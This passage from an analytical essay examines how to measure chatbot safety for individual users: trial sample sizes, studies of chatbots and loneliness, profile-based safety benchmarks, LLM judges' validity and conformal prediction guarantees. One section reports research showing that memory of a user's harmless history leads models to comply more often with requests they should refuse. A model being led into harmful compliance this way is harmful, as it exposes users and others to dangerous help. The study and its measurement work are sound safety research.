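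Effects are harder to check than risks. An effect is the difference between two rates, each measured in only half of the group, so measuring it takes about four times as many people as measuring a single rate with the same margin of error. The treated and untreated people must also be comparable. Randomisation ensures this, but in ordinary medical records the treated people may be sicker, and correcting a good model could then make it worse. Chang and colleagues assume that treated and untreated people with identical characteristics are comparable, but that isn't enough for a group of people whose characteristics differ.

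Another problem is that the paper's main proof uses a dataset that lists, for each person, the average effect among people exactly like them. Anyone who had such a dataset could look up the answer and wouldn't need to reconcile the models. An appendix gives a more useful version of the proof, which needs only the average effects in the groups where the models disagree.

Chang and colleagues ran no experiments, but they cite a study of three risk scores for heart disease. For at least 60% of the patients who might be given aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. Disagreement therefore matters in practice, although these scores predict who will get heart disease, not whom aspirin will help.

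### How many people a comparison takes

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, works out how much harder it is to compare effects than to estimate an average one. Suppose *N* people take part in a trial, half of them get the treatment, and outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The estimated average effect is the difference between two means, each based on *N*/2 people. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is

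√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*

To compare the effect in two equal halves of the trial, such as women and men, we need four means, each based on *N*/4 people. The standard error is then

√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*

If the standard error doubles, we need four times as many people for the same precision. If the difference between women and men is also half as large as the average effect, we need twice the precision, which multiplies the number of people by four again, to 16 times as many.

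Here are the approximate sample sizes that would give the chatbot trial an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, if 5% of users over 65 have an event with the advice and 4% have one without it.

| What the trial should detect | Participants over 65 |
|---|---|
| An average effect of one percentage point | 13,500 |
| A difference of one point between the effects in two equal halves | 54,000 |
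| A difference of half a point between them | 216,000 |

A trial with only the first 13,500 people would have about a 10% chance of detecting the half-point difference. If it did, the estimate would on average be more than three times the true difference, because only an exaggerated estimate would reach significance.

If one of two groups makes up a share *f* of the participants, detecting a difference in effect between the groups as large as the average effect takes 1/(*f*(1 − *f*)) times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. This multiple is lowest, at 4, when the groups are equal in size. It rises to 26 for a group like the over-65s, who are 4% of all the chatbot's users.

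The factor of 16 depends on Gelman's assumption that the difference is half the size of the average effect. If a treatment has an effect of 40 in one group and none in the other, the difference is twice the average effect, and the original sample is large enough. Among Ana's fellow users over 65, the difference in effect between those who take a blood thinner and those who don't is four times the average effect, and about 8,800 participants would be enough to detect it. Researchers rarely know in advance that a difference is so large. Gelman thinks they can still look for differences but should accept that the estimates will be very uncertain.

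### Chatbots and loneliness

Chatbot trials are small by these standards. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day, and blocked the assistants' websites with a browser extension. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations.

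The reduction was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it didn't depend on how much time they spent using AI each day. Zhao and colleagues had planned the sample to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so the average effect was already small for a study of this size, and comparisons between subgroups are less precise. They also didn't randomize when people joined ChatGPT, so long-standing users may differ from newer ones in age or occupation, which could explain why they responded more.

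About 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. This difference could have distorted the comparison, but the team found a similar average effect after reweighting the data to account for it.

Suppose Clara, who has had an account for three years, gave up AI for 14 days and felt much less lonely afterwards. The study is evidence that people like her are less lonely on average after 14 days without AI than they would be after one, but it doesn't show whether this was true of Clara. The average reduction would be 0.10 standard deviations if everyone's loneliness fell by that amount, or if 55% of people became less lonely by a whole standard deviation and 45% became lonelier by as much. Even if everyone benefited equally and scores followed a bell curve, a random member of the 14-day group would be less lonely than a random member of the one-day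 group only 53% of the time.

Clara's own improvement adds little evidence about the effect on her, because loneliness changes for many reasons. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of an AI wellbeing app, students became less lonely over the semester with or without the app, and loneliness fell only slightly more among those who had it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The chatbot was personalised for only some of them, but several attitudes towards AI changed mainly because people kept using it, whichever version they had.

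Participants' reports about themselves have the same weakness. When Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement and 8.8% described worse or mixed results. Those people were comparing the two weeks with their lives before, and could not observe the same two weeks with AI.

Subgroup findings also need a comparison group. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine combinations of text or voice and type of conversation for four weeks. Participants with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier at the end, after adjusting for their loneliness at the start. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so this result doesn't show that chatbots are worse for such people, who might have become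 lonelier anyway. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were also lonelier, but they chose how much time to spend, and loneliness may have led them to spend more.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, come closest to classifying individuals. They assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots that sought or avoided a personal relationship to different degrees. After four weeks, they found no average difference in emotional or social health between people with relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots. They also tracked how each person's responses changed, and 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less but became sadder when the week's conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign of dependency.

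The reported "number needed to harm" is 23, meaning that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person shows this pattern. That is a difference of about four percentage points, and the odds ratio implies rates of roughly 25% and 21%. Most of the people who showed the pattern with a relationship-seeking chatbot might therefore have shown it with the other kind. But the same number needed to harm is also consistent with the opposite extreme, in which the relationship-seeking chatbot caused the pattern in 25% of people and prevented it in a different 21%.

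### What the spread of outcomes can reveal

Some researchers try to find out whether everyone responds alike by comparing the spread of outcomes in treated and untreated groups. If a treatment lowered everyone's loneliness score by two points, the treated group's scores would be lower but just as widely spread as the untreated group's. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* reviewed published trials and found that in most of them, treatment scarcely changed the spread or even reduced it. It concluded that assuming a constant effect is reasonable for most such trials.

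Equal spread is what we would expect from a constant effect, but it doesn't prove one. If *D* is the effect on each person, then

variance of Y(1) = variance of Y(0) + variance of *D* + 2 × covariance of Y(0) and *D*

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, so each variance is 100. Individual effects could still have a standard deviation of 5, if their correlation with the untreated score is −0.25:

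100 + 25 + 2 × (−0.25 × 10 × 5) = 100

Such a correlation is plausible, since it only requires the loneliest people to benefit somewhat more than others. If the average effect is a fall of two points and the effects follow a bell curve, about 34% of people become lonelier, even though the spread of loneliness scores in the trial is the same with and without treatment. Without an assumption about the correlation, the standard deviation of individual effects could be anywhere from 0 to 20.

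A difference in the spread of outcomes between treated and control groups rules out a constant effect, but it doesn't identify who benefits. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* notes that a wider spread among treated patients could come from differences between individuals, or from two subgroups, one that benefits greatly and another for which the drug does little or even does harm.

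Comparing the spread is useless for an outcome like Ana's, which either happens or doesn't. Its variance is *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the event rate, so the variance adds no information beyond the rates.

### Repeating the comparison in one person

Suppose Ben talks to a chatbot for company, and his loneliness score is four points higher after a fortnight with it than after a fortnight without it. The chatbot may reliably make him lonelier, or he may just have had a bad fortnight. Senn has long argued that we can't distinguish a lasting personal response from chance variation if we measure each person only once under each condition, let alone if we measure them under only one. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, which he co-wrote, explains that we can distinguish them with a set of single-person trials, in which each person switches back and forth between treatments several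 times.

Suppose the chatbot's lasting effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each fortnight's score also varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4. The difference between a person's scores in a fortnight with the chatbot and one without it then has a variance of 3² + 4² + 4² = 41. The variance would be practically the same if the chatbot affected everyone equally and the chance variation had a standard deviation of about 4.5. One pair of fortnights per person is therefore not enough to tell these cases apart.

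A second pair can distinguish the two cases if enough people take part. In the first case, people whose scores differed more in the first pair will tend to show a larger difference in the second pair, with a correlation of 9/41, or about 0.22. In the second case, the correlation is zero.

We can also combine Ben's results with everyone else's. If we had no data on Ben, we would use the group's average effect, and if we had data on hundreds of fortnights, we could ignore the group. In between, a mixed model takes a weighted average of the two. After *k* pairs of fortnights, the weight on Ben's own average is

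9 / (9 + 32/*k*)

which is 22% after one pair and 53% after four. Suppose the chatbot lowers loneliness by one point on average, but over four pairs Ben has been three points lonelier with it. Our best estimate is that it makes him about one point lonelier. Unlike a causal forest's estimate, this one uses observations of Ben both with and without the chatbot. Even so, it describes his average response over many fortnights, and any particular fortnight could be an exception.

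Like Pearl's test with repeated headaches, this method can't be used for a fatal bleed. It also fails when the effect of one period carries over into the next. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the people who gave up AI were still less lonely than the others two weeks after they could use it again. If Ben responded similarly, the benefit of a break would lower his score during the next fortnight with the chatbot, making the chatbot look less harmful than it is. Longer gaps between periods would help only if he used no chatbot during them, but then he would be measuring the effect of returning after a long break.

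Repeated periods may also differ from one another. Kirk and colleagues found that, on a 100-point scale, people rated relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones in the first session but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations changes as Ben uses it, and its developer may replace the underlying model during his trial.

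### Better decisions without a true individual effect

Personalised estimates can still be very useful for decisions. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, of whom 2,000 take a blood thinner. Its advice raises the rate of adverse events from 4% to 6% among those 2,000 and lowers it from 4% to 3% among the rest.

| Who gets the advice | Expected adverse events |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 400 |
| Everybody | 360 |
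| Only users who don't take a blood thinner | 320 |

Using the estimates to decide who gets the advice prevents 40 events compared with giving it to everyone. But if each user's outcomes with and without the advice are fixed, no user has an effect of +2 or −1 percentage points. The advice causes an event for some users, prevents one for others and makes no difference to the rest. We can still choose the best policy because Dawid and Senn's rule uses only the conditional averages.

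The estimates don't have to be precise, since only an estimate with the wrong sign would change the decision. The developer can test the whole policy by randomly assigning new users to the targeted version or the one that advises everybody, and counting the events in each group.

Sometimes the developer won't know whether a user takes a blood thinner. Dawid and Senn argue that guessing doesn't help, and that the developer should use the average effect over everyone the user might be. Here that average is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 points, so this user should get the advice, even though a developer who knew more might have withheld it.

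Knowing the effect on someone wouldn't settle what they should do, even if the effect were the same for everyone. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* points out that patients differ in how they weigh benefits against harms and costs. One user over 65 might accept an extra percentage point of risk to avoid waiting a week for a doctor, while another would rather wait.

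## What safety tests for particular users measure

To estimate how an effect varies between people, we need outcomes from thousands of them, which a developer doesn't have before releasing a chatbot. A quicker method is to write down facts about an imaginary user, ask the chatbot a question, and rate how safe its answer would be for that user. The rater is usually another language model, called a judge.

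Early tests sorted users into a few broad types. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) used three: a typical adult, an adult with malicious intentions and an adult at risk of self-harm. It warned that "vulnerable" is a contested concept and that few people are only vulnerable or only malicious. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) used 157 profiles, built mainly from medical conditions and criminal records, and paired them with 1,507 instructions that might be harmless from most people but dangerous from someone with the given profile.

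### One answer, judged with and without a profile

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 48 questions about health and personal finance. The questions were written to resemble Reddit posts but contained no personal details. One was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan.

People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. They described each client with 14 facts, including age, income, debts, health and family situation. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as illness, poverty and isolation.

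The judge was OpenAI's o3. It rated the likelihood of harm, the severity of harm and the adequacy of the answer's safeguards, and combined these into a safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It scored the same answers without a profile and then for particular clients. These are the average scores:

| | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
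| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

For highly vulnerable clients, the score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"), although the answers hadn't changed. One of these clients, Aisha, is 17 and has recently regained weight after anorexia. The answer to the weight-loss question recommended eating less, weighing yourself once or twice a week and measuring your waist. It mentioned a history of disordered eating only in a note at the end.

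This answer seems worse for Aisha than for most people, but the size of the drop in score depends partly on the judge's instructions. When the judge saw a profile, it could subtract a point for a highly vulnerable client and add a point for a client with low vulnerability. Two clients' scores could therefore differ by two points even if the judge gave them identical ratings for likelihood, severity and safeguards. The actual differences between the two groups were between 2.3 and 2.6 points. The instructions also listed "generic advice ignoring user's specific constraints" as an example of a moderate likelihood of harm. Every answer was generic in this sense, because the models had no information about the clients.

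Kempermann and colleagues caution that the exact numbers depend on the instructions, the scale and the choice of judge, and they didn't compare the judge's scores with experts' scores. They consider the direction of the effect robust because it appeared for all three models in both subjects. But the same judge produced all six results with the same instructions, so an effect caused by the instructions would also appear in all six.

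### Telling the chatbot some of the facts

Real users often say something about themselves when they ask for advice, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second study. They added one, three or five facts about a client to each question and collected new answers. To choose the facts, they had ten professionals per theme rank all 14 by importance for safe advice, and had 100 regular users of language models rank them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

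When the question included the five most important facts, the scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4. The gap between the judge's scores with and without the full profile also narrowed. In finance, it fell from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9. In health, it fell from 2.2 to 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 2.1 to 1.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper calls the impact minimal, but that seems too pessimistic for finance, where the gap fell by roughly half or more.

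The choice of ranking made no significant difference, probably because the two rankings were so similar. On average, their top fives shared 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance. This suggests that people would volunteer much of what an adviser needs to know, but the professionals didn't always agree with one another about what that was. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their rankings scored 0.84 for managing debt and only 0.15 for substance use and other risky habits.

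Kempermann and colleagues point out that people may not disclose what they say they would. Real conversations also last longer than one question, and some chatbots remember earlier ones. The team used only three clients for each level of vulnerability in each theme, which isn't a representative sample of users.

### Scores that rise when the model sees the profile

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) always gives the judge the user's profile and varies whether the advising model also receives it. A higher score therefore means the judge preferred a different answer, whereas in Kempermann and colleagues' first study the answer stayed the same and only the judge's information changed.

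The PENGUIN test has 14,000 scenarios about subjects such as health, money and relationships. Half come from Reddit posts and half are synthetic. A user's profile contains up to ten facts. GPT-4o rates each answer from 1 to 5 for sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the user, and the safety score is the average of the three ratings. Across six models, the score rose from 2.79 without the profile to 4.00 with it.

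Some facts about the user raised the score much more than others. In a sample of 1,000 scenarios, the score was 3.12 with no facts, 3.33 with only the user's gender and 3.97 with only the state of their mental health. The most useful facts also varied between users, so Wu and colleagues built a system that chooses which facts to ask for before it gives advice. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised the score from 2.86 to 3.77.

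*CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score for students aged 7 to 22. Its 92,908 scenarios, in Chinese and English, cover 15 risks, including academic pressure, cheating and emotional dependence on AI. The student profiles have 14 attributes, such as age, personality and emotional state. Without the profile, none of the 18 models tested scored above 2.42 out of 5. In a sample of 500 scenarios, telling the model whether the student had recently succeeded or failed at something raised the score from 2.18 to 3.90.

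The highest-scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also the main judge and one of four models that helped write the scenarios. Jia and colleagues chose it as the judge because its ratings agreed best with those of ten human experts (rank correlation 0.83). Despite this good agreement, the judge may still have favoured answers that resembled its own.

PENGUIN and CASTLE also count qualities other than safety in the usual sense. Suppose telling a model that a student has just failed an exam makes its answer kinder and more specific, but no more sensitive to risk. If the ratings for empathy and fit rise from 2 to 5 while the rating for risk sensitivity stays at 2, the safety score doubles from 2 to 4.

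### When personal history makes answers worse

Knowing more about a user can also make a model less safe. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models with requests that they should refuse from any user. They compared versions that could draw on a user's earlier, harmless conversations with versions that had no memory. In their test, PS-Bench, memory raised the rate of harmful responses by between 15.8% and 243.7%, depending on the model and the memory system. The smallest of these increases was from 23.1% to 26.8% of requests, and the largest from 9.0% to 30.9%.

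When Guo and colleagues added conversations about a single theme to the history, harmful responses increased mainly for requests related to that theme. They think that a harmless background leads the model to treat a dangerous request as legitimate. Adding a step that checks for this mistake reduced the effect.

Personal information raises scores on PENGUIN and CASTLE but worsens them on PS-Bench. The results are compatible, because PENGUIN and CASTLE give higher scores to answers that take account of someone's circumstances, while PS-Bench counts the times a model helps with something it should have refused. A developer who adds memory to a chatbot could truthfully report that it became safer on one test and less safe on another. PS-Bench also measures whether the response is harmful in itself, so it doesn't estimate the risk to the person whose history the model used.

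### What the judge's rating refers to

A profile defines a reference class, which is everyone the listed facts describe. *PSG-Agent* (2025), a proposal for screening what AI agents do, explicitly treats risk as a function of the user's profile and past interactions. As with any reference class, adding a fact can change the verdict. PENGUIN's profiles might describe Ana's health only as "chronic illness", and a judge who saw only this might accept advice to take ibuprofen for a headache. A judge who saw an equally accurate profile that also said she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, should reject the advice.

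The 5% risk for users over 65 came from counting adverse events, whereas a judge's rating doesn't come from a count. Kempermann and colleagues' judge gives a likelihood of 4 when harm "could reasonably occur" and 5 when it is "probable", but the instructions don't give frequencies for these words. Even if we knew that 5% of people like Aisha relapsed after following the answer, we couldn't tell whether a rating of 4 was too high. If the judge gave percentages, we could at least check their calibration.

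The ratings also leave out what the person would otherwise have done. James, another of the invented clients, earns $18,000 a year, owes $3,500 on credit cards and has no savings. He asks what to do with a small inheritance. The answer suggests putting it in a savings account while he decides, then paying off expensive debts, among other steps. Kempermann and colleagues consider the savings account damaging because his debt costs him over 20% a year and the account would pay about 4%. If the inheritance is enough to clear the debt, each month's delay costs him roughly $47 compared with paying it off at once. But if he would otherwise have spent the money, the same advice leaves him able to clear the whole debt.

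Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study of AI financial advice in which researchers simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice and compared this with how people actually behave. Most simulated users over 30 built meaningful savings, whereas about 40% of the people who had written the prompts had less than $10,000. This comparison gives "better off" a definite meaning, though only for people who would follow the advice as faithfully as the simulated users did.

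### Agreement with human raters

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its ratings with people's. *LLJ Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to document such judges, lists correlation with human judgments among the common forms of evidence. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between GPT-4o and human raters on 350 cases. This is a good reason to let GPT-4o replace the raters, but the raters could also be wrong about what would happen to the user, because they were predicting from a written answer and a profile.

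*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) has the same limitation. It tests LLM judges on responses to users who show signs of psychosis, and validates the judges by their agreement with a human consensus. One criterion marks a response down for supporting a delusion because this could strengthen the user's belief. That seems likely, but agreement between raters doesn't show how often it happens.

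Judges may also fail to use a profile properly. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they can learn from new information but rarely change a verdict when the context conflicts with their prior assumptions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges also differ from one another in inconsistent ways. Replacing the judge could therefore change Aisha's score, just as using a different model changed Ana's estimated risk.

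### Judging whether advice suits the person

Someone who builds these tests could answer that a rating may assess only whether the advice suits the circumstances in the profile, and needn't predict anything. Telling a girl who is recovering from anorexia to measure her waist is bad advice, even if she ignores it or comes to no harm. We criticise a doctor who prescribes penicillin without asking about allergies, even if the patient turns out to have none. A rating of this kind doesn't require Aisha to have a true risk of relapse. It is closer to Burri's proposal that we judge risky conduct by rules of due care instead of by a number for each person.

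The defence works well for *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a model can tell if a prescription is safe for a given patient. Its 5,001 scenarios cover 87 common medications and describe each patient by 20 attributes, including current medicines and kidney function. A dose of ibuprofen that is fine for a healthy adult counts as unsafe for someone who has poor kidney function or takes warfarin. The verdicts come from drug references, and five medical students checked about 10% of the scenarios.

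A prescription is defined as safe here if none of 17 kinds of documented risk applies to the patient described. A patient with that profile could still have a bad reaction. About half of the safe cases look risky, so a model can't do well by flagging every patient with a long medical record. Many models did badly at first. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 64.5% of the safe prescriptions. This fell to 20.3% after training on worked examples, and to 13.1% after further training to write out the evidence for each risk before deciding.

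Before this training, removing the profile hardly changed the models' accuracy. The models that Khosravi and colleagues trained without profiles were 12 to 20 percentage points less accurate than the ones trained with them. Removing or swapping profiles is a useful check for any test of this kind, because it shows whether a model's verdict depends on the patient.

Drug references can support such verdicts because they draw on evidence about what happens to patients. An agreed standard is harder to find for a conversation about someone's distress. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When Safety Evals Select Against the Best Responses*, written by people who built mental health tests for chatbots, warns that such tests may penalise the responses a skilled practitioner would give. An answer that a test rates as suitable for a user's profile can therefore be the wrong thing to say to that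 user.

I think the defence succeeds, but it limits what a developer can claim. A high score can support the claim that a chatbot's answers took proper account of the listed facts, by a stated standard. Nobody has looked at what happened to the people those facts describe, so the score can't support a claim that the chatbot is unlikely to harm them.

### Comparing ratings with what happens to people

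A measurement's criterion validity is how well it predicts the outcome we care about. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) tested this for an LLM judge that scored sales conversations, and found that its scores for memory of context had no association with sales. The paper says that researchers who evaluate dialogue have largely neglected whether their measurements predict outcomes. It also gives a warning from medicine, where a treatment can improve a biomarker while patients get worse.

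For safety ratings, we would need a study that follows real users. Suppose a developer records the relevant facts about people with questions about their medication, and saves the chatbot's answer to each question. A judge rates every answer for the person who asked. A random half of the people then see their answer, while the others get a leaflet written by pharmacists, and the researchers later count adverse events in both halves. Here are two results they might find:

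| Judge's rating of the answer | Events with the answer | Events with the leaflet, result A | Events with the leaflet, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Unsafe | 8% | 8% | 3% |

In both results, people whose answers the judge rated unsafe had four times as many events as the others after seeing those answers. But in result A, they had just as many with the leaflet. The judge had picked out frail people, who would have fared equally badly without the chatbot. In result B, the judge had picked out advice that raised the risk compared with the leaflet. A study that followed only people who saw the chatbot's answers couldn't tell the two results apart. This matters for Kempermann and colleagues' scores, which are lowest for the people with the most problems.

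With the rates in result B, the study would need about 650 people with unsafe-rated answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The greater obstacle is that researchers can't knowingly give vulnerable people advice they expect to be dangerous. A developer could instead use saved answers that people have already received, and have a judge rate them without knowing what happened next. Since a chatbot's answers vary at random, the developer could compare similar users who asked the same question but got better-rated or worse-rated answers, if those users agreed to report how they fared. In this comparison, the alternative would be another answer from the same chatbot.

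No published study seems to test whether safety ratings for particular users predict harm to those users. The trial by Akbulut and colleagues compared personalised chatbots with an explicit alternative, but it measured outcomes such as closeness to the AI, reliance on it and willingness to share personal information.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, with a randomised trial of 2,302 people in the UK. Some participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and others had a casual conversation. Of those who discussed a personal matter, 75% later said they had followed the advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. The advice had no significant long-term effect on wellbeing compared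 with casual conversation.

Luettgau and colleagues also automatically graded the safety of the conversations, so they had both safety grades and later wellbeing data for the same people. Comparing the two would show whether people whose conversations received low safety grades fared worse, but not whether the advice caused the difference.

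## What a safety guarantee for each user could promise

Suppose a developer promises that its chatbot will harm no more than 0.1% of its million users in a year. This is a marginal guarantee, because it limits the rate of harm averaged over all users. The chatbot could harm 1,000 people without breaking the promise, and those people could be, for example, all the users who take a particular heart drug.

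A conditional guarantee limits the rate within each group of users who share the same characteristics, so the rate among people who take the heart drug would be at most 0.1%. This is closer to what a user wants to know, but much harder to provide.

### An average over all users

The standard way to get a marginal guarantee for a prediction is conformal prediction. It turns a model's prediction into a range that contains the real outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) describe a simple version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Suppose a model predicts users' blood pressure a month after they follow a chatbot's advice:

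1. The developer trains the model on some users and sets aside 19 others.
2. For each of the 19, it calculates how far the prediction was from the real value. In order, the errors are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 20 mmHg.
3. It multiplies 90% by 20 (one more than the number of errors), which gives 18, and takes the 18th smallest error, 12.
4. If the model predicts 135 for a new user, the range is 135 ± 12, or 123 to 147.

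If the new user comes from the same population as the 19, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The range misses the real value only if the error takes one of the last two places, which has a 10% chance of happening. An inaccurate model makes larger errors and so produces wider ranges, but they still contain the real value at least 90% of the time.

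That 90% is an average over everyone who might use the system. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor could be right 95% of the time overall but always wrong about patients under 25.

Rare harms make this worse. If 1% of users have an adverse event, a developer who tells everyone that they won't have one is right 99% of the time but wrong about every person who does. Vovk (2012) shows in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* how to correct this by calibrating separately for each outcome. In a spam detection test with a 5% target error rate, the ordinary method was wrong about 3.6% of genuine emails and 9.1% of spam. With separate calibration, both rates were close to 5%. For the chatbot, this method would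 include an adverse event among the possible outcomes for at least 95% of the people who go on to have one. Hu's proof that calibration fails among such people doesn't rule this out, because the method can list both outcomes for the same person. If it lists both for most users, though, most users learn very little from it.

### A promise to every possible user

Without further assumptions, nobody can give a useful guarantee of this kind that holds for every possible user. Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved this for numerical outcomes, such as blood pressure, in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. Vovk's version of the result also covers yes-or-no outcomes.

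The proof compares two worlds. In the first, the chatbot never harms anyone. The second is identical, except that one user in a trillion matches Ana's description, down to her weight in grams and the wording of her question, and the chatbot harms all of them. A developer with a million records has at most a one in a million chance of having seen one of these users, so the data would almost certainly look the same in both worlds, and the developer's method would give Ana the same answer.

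A 95% guarantee for every possible user must also hold in the second world. Anyone with Ana's description is certain to be harmed there, so the method must list harm among that person's possible outcomes at least 95% of the time. But the method can't distinguish the two worlds, so it must list harm almost as often in the first world, where the chatbot is harmless. Since we can replace one in a trillion with any smaller number, it must in fact list harm at least 95% of the time in the first world too.

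The same argument applies to any outcome and any user, if each exact description is rare enough. For blood pressure, the method would have to include every possible number at least 95% of the time, so its ranges would usually be infinitely wide. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a method could satisfy the guarantee without looking at any data, by giving a random 95% of users a range that covers every outcome and the rest an empty range. They also stress that a method that satisfies the guarantee for every possible population is uninformative even when the actual population is simple.

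The result doesn't show that Ana is in danger, or that a given method works badly for her. If we assume that people who are nearly alike have nearly the same risk, we can learn about Ana's risk from people similar to her. Under assumptions of this sort, Lei and Wasserman's own method gets arbitrarily close to conditional coverage as the data grow. But an undiagnosed allergy or a rare drug interaction could make Ana respond very differently from people whose records look almost the same as hers. A developer who relies on the assumption should therefore state it as part of the promise.

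Barber and colleagues ask whether it would help to ignore very small groups. Suppose we want ranges that are right 95% of the time in every group containing at least a tenth of the population. We could make them right 99.5% of the time overall. Even if all the errors fell in one tenth of the population, the error rate there would be 0.5% / 10% = 5%. The ranges would be much wider than ordinary 95% ranges, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it must work for every such group in every possible population.

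The same arithmetic applies to the million users. To guarantee a harm rate of at most 0.1% in every possible group of 1,000, the developer could allow only one harm in the whole million.

### What zero harms can show

Suppose a developer has followed *n* users who resemble Ana, and none of them was harmed. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the highest rate at which all *n* would go unharmed at least 5% of the time. It is the rate *r* for which (1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05, a special case of a formula Vovk gives for any number of errors.

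| Similar users, none harmed | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 1 | 95% |

If none of a million users were harmed, the upper bound on the chance of harm to a randomly chosen user would be about three in a million. Suppose the developer divides the users by ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether they are over 65 or take a blood thinner, and each fact splits every group in half. This gives 1,024 groups of about 977 people, and the bound for each group is 0.3%. If the developer wants 95% confidence that all 1,024 bounds are correct, each bound rises to about 1%. With 15 facts, the groups have about 31 members and the separate bounds are about 9%. With 20 facts, each group has about one person and the bound is 95%.

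The bound rises in this example only because the developer is making a more specific claim with the same records. Nobody's risk has changed, and nobody has been harmed. A developer could lower the bound by using a statistical model to borrow information from similar groups, but the result would depend on the model's assumptions.

### A list of groups

As a compromise, the developer can choose a list of groups in advance and make a promise to each. If the groups don't overlap, it can run the conformal procedure separately in each. For 90% ranges, each group needs at least nine set-aside users, because with fewer the range is infinitely wide. Vovk suggests keeping the typical group above about 100.

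Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) extend this to overlapping groups in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*. One version of their method gives exactly 90% coverage in every group on the list, but it uses random numbers, so the same user could get different ranges at different times. The version without random numbers gives at least 90%, and the excess is at most the number of listed groups divided by the expected number of set-aside users in the group. With 20 groups and about 400 set-aside users over 65, the excess for that group is at most 20/400, or five percentage points. The method can also protect against specified changes in the mix of users, such as an influx of older people.

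These guarantees resemble multicalibration and, like it, don't cover groups that nobody listed. Suppose the list includes users over 65 and users who asked a pharmacist. Each group can have 90% coverage even if the range is wrong for all three people who belong to both, since they make up less than 1% of either group. Adding the three as their own group doesn't help much, because three people are too few to calibrate a useful range.

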